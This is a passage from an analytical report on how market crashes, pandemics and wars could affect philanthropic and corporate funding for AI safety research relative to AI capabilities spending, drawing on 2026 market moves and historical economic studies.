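| Offer price | $83 | $112 billion |
| 19 November, first close | $97.17 | $131 billion |
| 24 November, lowest close | $81.91 | $111 billion |
| 30 November | $106.45 | $144 billion |
| 4 December, highest close | about $126 | about $170 billion |

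The pledge therefore gained about $60 billion in ten days, more than a hundred times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. No charity had more cash as a result, because the founders were still in their lock-up and can change their minds. If the news site *TechCrunch* is right about the terms of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, the rise may also have allowed the board to add more shares to the fund, which it can do once the price reaches about $124.50. The close on 4 December was slightly above that.

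Some of the rise may have little to do with Anthropic's prospects. Nasdaq had announced that the company would join its Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and funds that copy an index must buy the shares in it. Before the rebound, the analytics firm Intropic had estimated that such funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, presumably meaning the shares available to trade. Many insiders could not yet sell, and the first large batch of their shares was not due for release until 15 December. The price on 4 December was therefore set in a market with unusually eager buyers and few sellers.

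### Bitcoin and the encryption warning

Bitcoin fell for a different reason. Owners prove their coins are theirs with cryptographic signatures, so anyone who could break that cryptography could steal the coins. On 2 December, US security agencies urged companies and government bodies to upgrade their encryption because of recent advances in AI. They said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the next day bitcoin fell by almost 14% to its lowest price since August 2024. It then recovered slightly to $52,838, a loss of 10.6%, BNN Bloomberg reported.

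Bitcoin kept falling. It dropped below $50,000 on 4 December, and ABC News' *Why is bitcoin plunging?* (2026) put it at about $47,600 on 7 December, 25% lower than five days earlier. The experts ABC News interviewed mainly blamed the warnings about encryption, and Deutsche Bank also pointed to expected rises in interest rates. The decline had begun well before those warnings. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, calculates that bitcoin had lost more than 40% since early September, a fall comparable to Nvidia's.

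Ether, the cryptocurrency that Tallinn once used to set his minimum giving, fell by only 8% in the week to 7 December, a third of what bitcoin lost in five days. But International Business Times' *The Bitcoin Crash Is Showing No Signs Of Abating* (2026) reported on 5 December that ether was already at its lowest since the end of 2022. If Tallinn still used his old rule, his minimum for 2026 would be lower than for any year since then.

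The same news may have helped Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares reached a record on 3 December as investors weighed the push for new encryption. A model that can find weaknesses in widely used cryptography is evidence of a powerful product, but it also gives people a reason to distrust bitcoin. Such news makes donors who hold shares in AI companies richer and those who hold cryptocurrency poorer. Tallinn, who has a stake in Anthropic and has long held cryptocurrency, would be partly protected.

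### Together on the worst days, apart by December

| Date | Anthropic | Nvidia | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | −8.5% | −14% | Fell |
| 24 November | −6.5% | Fell sharply | No figure |
| 30 November | +15.9% | +1.4% | Crypto-linked shares fell |
| 3 December | +8.3% | Opened 3.3% lower | Bitcoin down almost 14% at its lowest |
| 4 December | More than +4% | −7.8% | Bitcoin fell below $50,000 |

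On 20 November the S&P 500 lost 3.7%, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026) also lists losses in Asian markets and cryptocurrencies. A donor with half their money in Anthropic and half in Nvidia would have lost about 11% that day. On 4 December a donor with the same split would have lost about 2%, because Anthropic's gain offset half of Nvidia's fall.

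Investors' worries on 4 December were narrower. The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reported that most shares outside technology were rising during the day. Nvidia was expected to miss a deadline for filing its quarterly report. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target. Weak revenue at OpenAI can be good news for a competitor, and investors may have concluded that Anthropic was winning customers. If so, when either the OpenAI Foundation or the donors who own Anthropic shares lose money, gains by the other could partly offset the loss. The size of this effect is hard to measure because OpenAI has not listed and its shares have no daily price.

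Owning shares in several chip makers would not have reduced the loss. Only Nvidia had the problem with its accounts, but The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) reports that AMD fell 8.02% that day, Broadcom 7.82% and Nvidia 7.81%. Meta fell just 0.3%.

Moskovitz's holdings also sometimes moved in different directions. On the morning of 2 December, Anthropic was up 5.7% from its opening price while Asana was down 4.5% (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain*, 2026). An AI model that can organise a team's work might replace some of the software Asana sells, which would make the two shares a natural hedge. One morning's prices can't establish that, and Moskovitz's Anthropic stake is now in a separate nonprofit anyway.

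These few weeks are too short to estimate the correlation used in the formula for effective funders. By 4 December Anthropic had only ten daily changes in its closing price. With so few, two unrelated assets could easily show a correlation anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6 by chance. Daily correlations may also mislead a grantmaker who sets a budget once a year. Anthropic and Nvidia could move in opposite directions every week and still both end a bad year far lower. Meta and bitcoin both ended 2022 far lower.

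The evidence counts against treating the donors' wealth as a single bet on AI. Trouble at one company or a scare about encryption can hurt some donors and spare others. But most of the assets fell together when investors lost confidence in AI as a whole, and a rise in interest rates could have the same effect. In early December, traders saw about a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that month, and they expected two more rises in 2027. A pandemic or war would also be a shared shock, and probably a larger one.

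### Grantmakers' plans so far

No major AI safety funder appears to have announced a cut, a pause or a higher standard for grants because of the 2026 sell-offs. Coefficient instead raised its commitment to GiveWell in July, the month of the first sell-off, and Manifund's November estimates of AI safety funding for 2026 totaled slightly more than the mid-year ones.

Funders may have lost little. Donors with Anthropic shares were richer in early December than at the listing, and Meta's stock had held up much better than Nvidia's on the days for which figures are available for both.

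It is also too early to expect a response. Meta's shares peaked in September 2021, but Open Philanthropy reduced its GiveWell plans only ten months later and paused AI safety commitments four months after that. At the same pace, the first cuts after the October 2026 peak would come in August 2027, and cuts to AI safety would follow that December.

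## What a pandemic or war would add to a market crash

In the crashes of 2008 and 2022, donors became poorer, but banks kept making payments and most people could still do their jobs. A pandemic or war could push share prices down just as far and also kill people, cause inflation, close stock exchanges and give donors urgent new causes to support. Economists have measured some of these effects in past disasters, but a general nuclear war has no precedent.

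### How often crashes and depressions coincide

*Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, a 2009 study by the economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa, covers the United States and 33 other countries, in some cases back to 1870. Barro's summary of the study, *What Are the Odds of a Depression?*, defines a crash as a loss of at least 25% on shares after inflation, and a depression as a fall of at least 10% in output or consumption per person. The study found 251 crashes and 97 depressions, and in 71 cases a crash and a depression occurred together.

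Only 28% of the crashes therefore came with a depression, though a crash still makes a depression much more likely than usual. Because 73% of the depressions came with a crash, a donor preparing for a depression should expect a crash too.

Of the 71 combined cases, 30 (42%) were associated with wars. Many of the others happened in peacetime, such as Finland's around 1990, when shares lost 47% and the economy shrank by 13%. Barro put the chance of a US depression after the 2008 crash at about one in five. No depression followed, and Barro and Ursúa (2011) found in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* that no country in their samples had crossed the 10% threshold by 2009.

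In the same paper, the two economists counted 183 falls in output of at least 10% across 40 countries. On average, output fell by 21% and took 3.6 years to reach its lowest point. A research group with a year's savings would run out of money long before then. The Second World War accounted for 25 of the 183 falls, with an average fall of 37%, and Germany's output fell by 74%.

Even these averages may understate the damage because, as Barro and Ursúa point out, a country whose economy is almost totally destroyed is unlikely to leave any data. The United States economy, by contrast, grew strongly during the Second World War, when almost none of the fighting took place on its territory.

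A war can also make people poorer without a large fall in output. In Britain, consumption per person fell by 17% in each world war because so much of what the country produced went to the military, although total output never fell by as much as 10%.

### Share prices in pandemics and wars

The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed about 40 million people, or 2.1% of the world's population. It overlapped with the First World War, so *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020) separated their effects by comparing countries with different numbers of flu and combat deaths. The table gives the paper's estimates for a country with the worldwide flu death rate and for one with the average rate of combat deaths. The effect of war on inflation is calculated from the paper's results.

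| | Influenza | First World War |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | −6% | −8% |
| Yearly return on shares, after inflation | −28 points | −19 points |
| Yearly return on short-term government bills, after inflation | −14 points | −13 points |
| Inflation | +21 points | +13 points |

The pandemic's estimated effect on shares is not statistically significant, so the true effect could be much smaller. The evidence on government bills, which are short-term loans to a government, is stronger and more worrying for anyone who keeps savings in safe assets. Bills hold their value in an ordinary crash, but they lost value in these disasters, partly because of inflation. Barro and colleagues found that the pandemic's effect on prices may have reversed within a few years, while the war's effect lasted.

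The United States had a much lower flu death rate, 0.52%, which would reduce the return on shares by only about 7 points. *Do Global Pandemics Matter for Stock Prices?* (Del Angel, Fohlin and Weidenmier, 2021) used weekly prices for 149 companies on the New York Stock Exchange and found that the pandemic had a larger effect. Prices tended to be low when deaths were high, with a correlation of −0.73, and the death rate explained up to 24% of the market's unpredicted movements. All nine industries in the study suffered. The end of the war pushed prices up early in this period, and the study could adjust for that only roughly, by counting newspaper stories about the war.

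Wars have had very different effects on American shares. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Charitable Giving Fared During Crises in U.S. History* (2001), shares fell 24.5% in the 30 days after Germany invaded France in May 1940, and were still down 21% a year later. They fell only 3% in the 30 days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. Investors may already have expected the United States to enter the war.

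Early 2020 is the best test of how the assets of AI safety's current donors behave in a pandemic. The S&P 500 fell 34% between 19 February and 23 March. At around the same time, Meta's shares fell by about a third and bitcoin by about half, so owning several of these assets gave little protection. All three ended the year higher than they started it, and a donor who didn't have to sell in March had no lasting loss.

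### What donors gave in the Depression, the Second World War and 2020

*Sources of Private Domestic Philanthropy* (Dickinson, 1970) estimates American giving from 1929 to 1959. The table shows some of these estimates in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The total also includes bequests, company gifts and the endowment income of charities that are not foundations.

| | 1929 | 1933 | 1939 | 1945 |
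|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts from living donors | 1,084 | 700 | 1,177 | 2,762 |
| Foundations' income from endowments | 82 | 63 | 86 | 148 |
| Total | 1,787 | 1,238 | 1,925 | 3,938 |

Total giving fell by 31% between 1929 and 1933, and gifts from living donors fell by 35%. Neither passed its 1929 level until 1939. The economy shrank by 46% in dollar terms, so Americans gave away a larger share of what they produced. Consumer prices fell by about a quarter, so donations could buy only about a tenth less in 1933 than in 1929.

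Richer donors may have cut back more. Magness (2017), in *Philanthropy and the Great Depression*, found a steep fall in charitable deductions on income tax returns, even after adjusting for inflation, which lasted into the late 1930s. Few Americans paid income tax at the time, so these deductions mostly reflect giving by wealthy people, whereas Dickinson's totals include estimates for everyone else.

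Dickinson estimated foundations' income rather than their grants, working backwards from the assets they held in 1957. The foundation figures therefore can't show whether foundations protected their grantees.

American giving roughly doubled during the Second World War, as incomes rose and higher tax rates made deductions more valuable. That increase is a poor guide to giving in a war that destroys American cities or cuts the country off from its suppliers.

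The Lilly Family School of Philanthropy's *Giving USA 2021* (2021) estimated that total US giving also rose in 2020, by 5.1%, and that foundation giving rose by 17%, to $88.55 billion. The school credited the stock market's recovery in the second half of the year, which followed a large government rescue package and progress on vaccines. Philanthropy Network's *Giving USA* (2022) reports that giving in 2021 was only 0.7% lower than in 2020 after inflation.

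Most foundations did not give away a larger fraction of their assets in 2020. Sato and Dayal (2021), in *Did foundation giving and payout shift in 2020?*, surveyed 601 large American funders. Nearly two thirds gave more than in 2019, but only 43% of private foundations with endowments raised their payout rate. The typical rate was still 5%, the legal minimum. One funder said its assets had grown, so the same percentage produced larger grants. Another had cut spending because markets were volatile.

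A pandemic could therefore turn out very differently if markets stayed low for three or four years. Foundations might raise their payout rates for a year, as many did in 2009, but the slow recovery of the 1930s would be a better guide to the years after that.

### Whether relief takes money from other causes

Donors quickly funded relief in 2020. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Disaster Giving Goes Mostly to Immediate Relief, Not Prevention or Long-Term Recovery* (2023) reports that foundations and similar grantmakers gave $5.2 billion in response to disasters that year, up from $352 million in 2019. The Lilly school estimates that total foundation giving rose by almost $13 billion. The two counts cover slightly different grantmakers, but they suggest that foundations could have paid for all the extra relief without cutting their other work. The surge was also brief, as funding for COVID-19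 fell by 31% in 2021.

Studies of smaller disasters mostly find that donations for relief add to other giving rather than replace it. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) used tax records to study giving after 327 deadly American tornadoes between 2002 and 2017. In places in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, donations rose by about $2 million for each death, and local charities did not lose donations. In an earlier version of the paper, they could rule out that more than 16% of the new giving was diverted from other charities.

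Disaster appeals can change when people give to other charities without changing how much they give. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017), in *Lift and Shift*, followed more than 100,000 British donors through six national appeals for disasters overseas. Gifts to unrelated charities rose in the first five weeks, then fell below normal, leaving the 20-week total unchanged. A charity that looked at its income two months after an appeal might wrongly conclude that it had lost donors. A researcher writing in Generocity (2021) similarly found no evidence that donations after the attacks of 11 September 2001 reduced support for other causes.

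However, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that after foreign disasters, donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% over six weeks while political donations fell by 18.8%. If their supporters see them as political, groups that campaign for AI laws might be more exposed to this effect than technical research groups.

None of these studies covers donors who had just lost half their wealth. The studies also deal mostly with households, which can give more to charity by spending less on something else. A grantmaker with a fixed annual budget has to take the money for a new grant from another grant. One foundation told Sato and Dayal that it had paid for COVID-19 grants "in lieu of other grants".

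Several of AI safety's funders, including Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, also work on preventing pandemics, so a pandemic would put the two causes in unusually direct competition for money. Staff who had warned about pandemics for years would have a strong case for more funding, and the easiest place to find it might be the AI budget.

### What neither 2008 nor FTX contained

In the crashes of 2008 and 2022, a donor could still sell shares on any normal working day, but a war can close the exchange. When war broke out in 1914, the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for more than four months. Tokyo's exchange closed in August 1945 and did not reopen until May 1949. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Moscow suspended share trading for nearly a month, and most foreign owners still couldn't sell when it resumed.

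While stock markets are closed, a donor with billions in shares but little cash may be unable to pay a grant. A research group with ten weeks' savings would run out of money before a four-month closure ended, even if all its donors were still rich on paper. Donors could try to borrow against their shares, but lenders would struggle to value shares that nobody could trade.

Cash can also become inaccessible. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every American bank for about a week. In 1940 the US government froze the American assets of Denmark, Norway and other occupied countries. AI safety research depends on payments across borders, because the funders Jaan Tallinn and Macroscopic Ventures are Estonian and Swiss, and many research groups are British. A war between major powers could block some of these payments for years.

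Inflation reduces what savings can buy. If prices and salaries rise by 21%, as prices did in a typical country during the 1918–20 pandemic, a reserve that would have covered 12 months of salaries covers about 10. A multi-year grant also loses value if its amount is fixed in dollars. In extreme cases, such as Germany in 1923, inflation makes cash and bonds worthless.

Governments can also take property, or an enemy can destroy it. After the 1917 revolution, the Bolsheviks nationalised Russia's banks and large companies without compensating shareholders. If the US government took over an AI company during a war, it would owe the owners compensation, but they might wait years for it. A war over Taiwan would threaten the factories that make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Donors' AI shares could then lose much of their value even if the donors were far from the fighting.

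A disaster could also kill the people who give the money away. The main AI safety funders employ only about 110 full-time staff for this work, around 70 of them at Coefficient. At the death rate of the 1918–20 flu pandemic, two or three of them would die, which wouldn't stop the organisations from working. If a disease killed a third of the population, the funders would lose dozens of people who know which researchers deserve support, and the survivors might be too ill or grief-stricken to work.

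The death of a single major donor could do more financial damage. A foundation can continue after its founders die, but wealth they have not yet donated has to pass through their estates, which can take years to settle. Their heirs may also have other priorities.

Many of the donors, grantmakers and researchers live in the San Francisco Bay Area, London or Washington. All three are plausible targets in a nuclear war, and a few bombs could kill a large share of the people in the field. Their concentration in these places would matter little in a pandemic, because most researchers could work from home if they still had electricity and internet access.

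After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy could help stranded groups because it still had money and staff. In a global catastrophe, every funder that could help might be in trouble at the same time. Governments borrowed heavily to support their economies in 2020, but a government that was also fighting a major war would have less money to spare.

### At which point funding stops mattering

A grant helps AI safety only if it can pay for research that would not otherwise happen and someone is still building potentially dangerous AI systems. How far these conditions hold depends on the disaster.

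In a severe but recoverable pandemic, both would probably hold. Barro and colleagues calculated that the 1918–20 death rate would mean about 150 million deaths today, including 6.8 million in the United States if the same rate applied there. Even after a disaster on that scale, banks, universities and computers would still exist, and many researchers would be able and willing to work, so a shortage of money could be the main reason they stopped.

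A regional nuclear war, for example between India and Pakistan, could at first leave AI safety's main donors and researchers unharmed. Markets would crash and trade would suffer, but hunger might be the greater danger. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. In 2022 climate modellers estimated that the largest war they considered between the two countries could starve more than two billion people. Other modellers expect much less smoke, and therefore far fewer deaths.

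If the pessimistic estimates were right, many donors would reasonably prioritize food over AI research. Money would still matter to AI safety in countries that could feed themselves and keep their banks open, but researchers elsewhere would need food and fuel more than grants.

After a general nuclear war between the United States and Russia, the effect of donors' losses on AI safety would no longer matter. The same modellers estimated that such a war could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Current donors' shares would probably be worthless, and most large data centres and their supply chains would be gone. If AI development continued in a country that escaped the worst damage, safety research could still be valuable there, but other funders would have to pay for it.

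Regional wars could therefore fall on either side of the dividing line, depending on whether rich countries can still produce food, run power grids and make payments, rather than on how far share prices fall.

### A stress test

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, of how a severe pandemic or limited war could affect funding if banks and markets still worked afterwards. It starts with the $1.78 billion that the main funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026 and assumes that their assets lose 60% of their value. A loss that large would be extreme for all the donors together, but Meta's shares, bitcoin and ether each lost more than 60% during 2022 without a depression.

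| Assumptions | Funding left | Compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | $1.78 billion | 3.2 times as much |
| Assets fall 60%, pass-through of one half | $1.25 billion | 2.2 times as much |
| Assets fall 60%, pass-through of one | $0.71 billion | 29% more |
| The same, and a quarter of the money left goes to relief | $0.53 billion | 4% less |
| Pass-through of one, and Coefficient stops giving | $0.31 billion | 44% less |
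| The same, and a quarter of the money left goes to relief | $0.23 billion | 58% less |

If asset losses reduced giving at the same rate as they did for independent foundations in 2009, about $1.6 billion would be left. But those foundations had lost much less than 60% of their assets, and a catastrophe might last for years.

Even with a pass-through of one, funding would be higher than in 2025, because so much growth was planned for 2026. Assets would have to fall by 69% to bring funding back to the 2025 level. Inflation would remove some of this margin. If prices rose by 21%, $0.71 billion would buy only what $0.59 billion did before.

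Comparing funding with 2025 can also understate the harm a crash would do. A group that doubled its staff in 2026 couldn't return to its 2025 budget without losing people. If funding stayed at $0.71 billion a year for 3.6 years, the average time output took to reach its lowest point in past disasters, the field would receive $3.8 billion less than if funding had stayed at the 2026 level.

Losing Coefficient would cut funding more than any other shock in the table. Coefficient provides 56% of the expected total, so losing it removes 56% of the remaining money in every case. By comparison, raising the pass-through from one half to one removes 43%, and sending a quarter of the money to relief removes 25%. Without Coefficient, even a pass-through of one half would leave $0.55 billion, slightly less than the field received in 2025.

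A crash alone probably wouldn't stop Coefficient from funding AI safety, since its 2022 pause on new commitments in the field lasted only a few months. A pandemic could lead it to move most of its AI budget to biosecurity or relief, and a war could freeze the assets behind its grants. If either happened, the other funders would have to raise their giving by about 130% from its post-crash level to replace the $0.4 billion that Coefficient would have given after a crash alone.

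## Whether AI companies would lose funding faster than safety researchers

In the stress test, losses on donors' assets alone cut philanthropic funding for AI safety by 30% to 60%. The same depression would hurt AI companies. If they lost a larger share of their funding, safety research would shrink in absolute terms but grow relative to AI development. In 2026, the companies began to spend more than they earned, which made them more vulnerable to a crash. However, a government is much more likely to rescue them than to rescue a charity.

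### The ratio and the amount

Let *s* be the fraction of its funding that safety research loses in a depression, and *c* the fraction that capabilities development loses. The ratio of safety funding to capabilities funding is then multiplied by

(1 − *s*) / (1 − *c*).

If *s* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.5, this is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so the ratio rises by 40%. If *s* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.2, it is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the ratio halves.

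Safety research has less money in both cases. Whether the ratio or the amount matters more depends on what determines when dangerous AI systems arrive. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion a year on capabilities and safety research receives $2 billion. The table shows how much safety research would receive before dangerous systems arrive, under two opposite assumptions about the timing.

| | Danger arrives after companies spend another $10 trillion | Danger arrives in ten years, whatever they spend |
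|---|---|---|
| No depression | $20 billion over 10 years | $20 billion |
| *s* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5 | $28 billion over 20 years | $14 billion |
| *s* = 0.6, *c* = 0.2 | $10 billion over 12.5 years | $8 billion |

If spending determines the date, a depression changes total safety funding by the same factor as the ratio, so the first depression helps. If the date is fixed, only *s* matters, and both depressions do harm. The truth is probably in between, because AI progress depends on new ideas as well as money.

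Cheaper computing after a crash would reduce the effective value of *c*. If capabilities funding halves but the price of computing falls by 30%, companies can buy 71% as much computing as before, so the effective value of *c* is 0.29 instead of 0.5. If *s* is 0.3, the ratio hardly changes. Safety groups gain less from cheap computing because they spend most of their money on salaries.

### How companies pay for AI development

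Most of the money for data centres comes from the operating cash flow of a few large companies, the cash their ordinary business brings in. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Spending was on course to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. Not all of this is capabilities spending, because data centres also serve existing customers and Amazon's spending includes warehouses.

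Analysts expect the shortfall to last. According to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026), summarising a report by S&P Global, the five companies' planned capital spending for the 2026 to 2028 financial years will use up all their operating cash flow. Between August and November 2026, analysts raised their forecast of the companies' combined net debt in 2028 from $141 billion to $285 billion.

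Companies are borrowing to cover the shortfall in funding for advanced computing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports the US Federal Reserve's finding that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for this purpose by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. Seven large technology companies had also made more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not count as debt, including leases that have not started and contracts they must pay whether or not they use the service.

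Meta's Hyperion data centre shows how such an arrangement works. According to 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, a joint venture owns about $30 billion of assets and owes $27 billion, which does not appear as debt in Meta's accounts. Meta rents the site on a series of four-year leases and must either renew them or pay under a guarantee of the site's value. With so much debt, a 10% fall in the project's cash flow could wipe out the owners' investment, and a larger fall would cost the lenders money.

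Companies also sell shares. Anthropic's offering raised $93.5 billion, more than the $81.3 billion first reported, because its banks used an option to sell extra shares. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) adds a private sale of $26 billion to that figure, though part of the combined total went to co-founders selling their own shares. Even Meta, with its large advertising profits, was selling $35 billion of stock in October, according to *Hyperscalers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026).

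AI revenue is growing, but Anthropic and OpenAI still lose money. The Korea Times put Anthropic's valuation at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, which implies sales of $30 billion to $40 billion, depending on which shares one counts. The two companies have promised to buy about $1 trillion of services from Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, or 40% of those four companies' combined order backlog. They can pay for these services only if their revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep funding them.

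The sources of funding therefore depend on one another. If investors stopped buying shares in AI developers, the developers might cancel orders that the cloud companies had borrowed money to fulfil. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) describes another link that worried the Federal Reserve, in which cloud companies and chip designers invest in smaller firms that then buy their products, and sometimes guarantee those firms' debts.

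### Which money would go first

New share sales would probably stop first, because investors can refuse to buy. Many AI and infrastructure companies had postponed their listings to 2027 by late November, when the S&P 500 was down less than 12%. Anthropic is better protected, since it has raised the equivalent of two to three years' revenue. OpenAI had not listed, so it would be more exposed if investors stopped buying shares in newly listed companies.

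Weaker companies would probably lose access to loans next. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) uses company filings and market prices to show how much lenders already distinguish between borrowers. On notes due in 2046, Oracle was paying 8.65% interest and Meta 7.35%. Insuring $10 million of debt owed by CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, cost $2.3 million up front and $500,000 a year, which adds up to almost half the insured amount over five years. The same insurance on Nvidia's debt cost about $660,000.

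Lenders might also refuse safer borrowers because they can't tell who would bear the losses. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that this uncertainty "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", as Lichtenberg reported. A credit shortage would hurt chipmakers mainly through lost orders, since they fund their own expansion from profits, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

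The largest companies' operating cash flow would probably last longest, but it doesn't protect them all equally. In the quarter to September, Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion in cash, and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. If it could neither borrow nor use its savings, it would have to cut that spending by 45%. If its cash flow also fell by a fifth, the cut would be 56%. For the five companies together, spending only slightly exceeds cash flow, so losing access to credit would not by itself force a large cut. A large cut would require a fall in their sales or a decision to build less.

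Rich companies sometimes decide to build less. Google's revenue grew by about 9% in 2009, but the company cut capital spending by two thirds, from $2.4 billion to $0.8 billion, while slightly raising its spending on research and development. In 2010 it raised capital spending to $4 billion. A company can therefore cut data centre construction deeply but briefly, without reducing its number of researchers.

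### Company research in past recessions

Company R&D tends to grow more slowly in recessions, although companies might be expected to do more of it when their staff have less other work. In *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007), the economist Gadi Barlevy offered an explanation that does not depend on a shortage of money. Competitors eventually copy an invention, so its owner wants to launch it in a boom, when the first few years of sales are worth most.

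Access to credit also affects how companies' research spending changes in a downturn. *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*, a 2012 study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, followed about 13,000 French companies from 1993 to 2004. In companies that could borrow easily, research made up a larger share of investment when sales were weak. In companies with poor access to credit, that share fell sharply in bad years and rose less in good ones. The effect appeared mainly in industries that rely on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer as collateral.

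A company's age also matters. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009), by James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen, examines the American R&D boom of the 1990s. Research spending at young technology companies rose and fell with their profits and share sales, but mature companies showed no such pattern. This suggests that Google and Microsoft should be able to protect their research in a depression. Anthropic and OpenAI are young, lose money and depend on investors, so they resemble the companies that cut research most, though few young companies have ever held as much cash as Anthropic.

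The totals from the last two crashes show how much depends on the kind of spending.

| US spending | After 2000 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Company R&D | Fell about 4% in 2002 | Fell about 4% by 2010 |
| Venture capital investment | Fell about 80% by 2003 | Fell about a third in 2009 |
| Telecom companies' capital spending | Fell by more than half by 2003 | Much smaller fall |

The AI build-out looks more like the telecom boom than like ordinary company R&D. Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for customers who did not arrive in time, and many went bankrupt. Internet companies later used the cable cheaply. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve thinks AI investment may soon outpace the telecom boom, although strong cash flow limited borrowing until 2026.

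To combine the two patterns in a rough calculation, suppose computing accounts for two thirds of capabilities spending and falls by half, while spending on research staff makes up the other third and falls by 4%. Total capabilities funding would then fall by about 35%, slightly more than the smallest loss in the stress test (30%) but much less than the 60% that a pass-through of one would cause. The 35% and 30% figures are close enough that cheaper computing, or a different split between computing and staff, could reverse their order.

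### Rescue and wartime funding

Government support is the main reason why *c* might be small even in a depression, but it would have to be very large to protect everything the companies now spend. If the five largest builders had to halve their $800 billion of annual capital spending, a government would need to provide $240 billion a year to limit the cut to 20%. By comparison, the American rescue of the car industry after 2008 cost about $80 billion in total, and the government recovered most of it.

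Politicians would have some reasons to try to rescue AI companies. Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* suggests that the United States might already "be in a recession" without data centre construction. The largest American banks also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers and related borrowers. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, expects the government to end up with the risk of AI debt. He builds on an argument by Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, that leading AI developers carry more legal liability than private investors can bear and should ask the government to nationalise them.

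These are commentators' predictions, and the official position has differed. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying other companies would replace any that failed. Public hostility to data centres would make a rescue harder to defend. Rescuing the banks would also not oblige anyone to train new models. After 2008 the US government rescued lenders that had lost money on mortgages, but house building stayed depressed for years.

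Protecting only the research at a few leading developers would cost much less than protecting the whole build-out. In 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in return for roughly $9 billion, most of which it had already promised the company as grants. A similar deal could keep an AI developer's best researchers together while data centre construction collapsed.

War would change the calculation more than a recession, because governments at war pay for weapons and intelligence without expecting a profit. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,000 research contracts with companies and universities, on subjects including radar and penicillin. If a government funded AI this way, *c* could be negative. If capabilities funding rose 20% and safety funding fell 30%, the ratio of safety to capabilities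 funding would fall by 42%. Part of the military money might go to safety research, since armed forces need systems that obey orders, but much of that work would be secret. If the war cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan, AI companies could not buy enough computing power, however much funding they had.

### Safety budgets inside AI companies

AI companies pay for a large but unknown part of safety research, so *s* depends partly on what they choose to cut. Suppose companies pay for half of it, capabilities funding falls by 50%, and all other funders cut their safety funding by 30%. If companies also cut their safety funding by 50%, total safety funding falls by 40% and the ratio of safety to capabilities funding rises by 20%. If they cut it by 75%, total safety funding falls by 52.5% and the ratio falls by 5%.

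The evidence is limited to a few cases. In 2022, while its share price was collapsing, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people, who had examined the possible harms of its products. Twitter cut most of its ethical AI team in the layoffs that followed Elon Musk's takeover. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The team had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven. Microsoft still had money for AI development, since it was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI at the time.

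These teams mostly worked on fairness, privacy and product design rather than on controlling advanced AI. Microsoft also kept other staff who worked on responsible AI. Nobody seems to have compared layoff rates for safety and product teams across the industry, and closures probably attract more attention than teams that survive.

Companies can also neglect safety when they have plenty of money. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI was growing fast, which suggests that competition can threaten safety work as much as a recession can.

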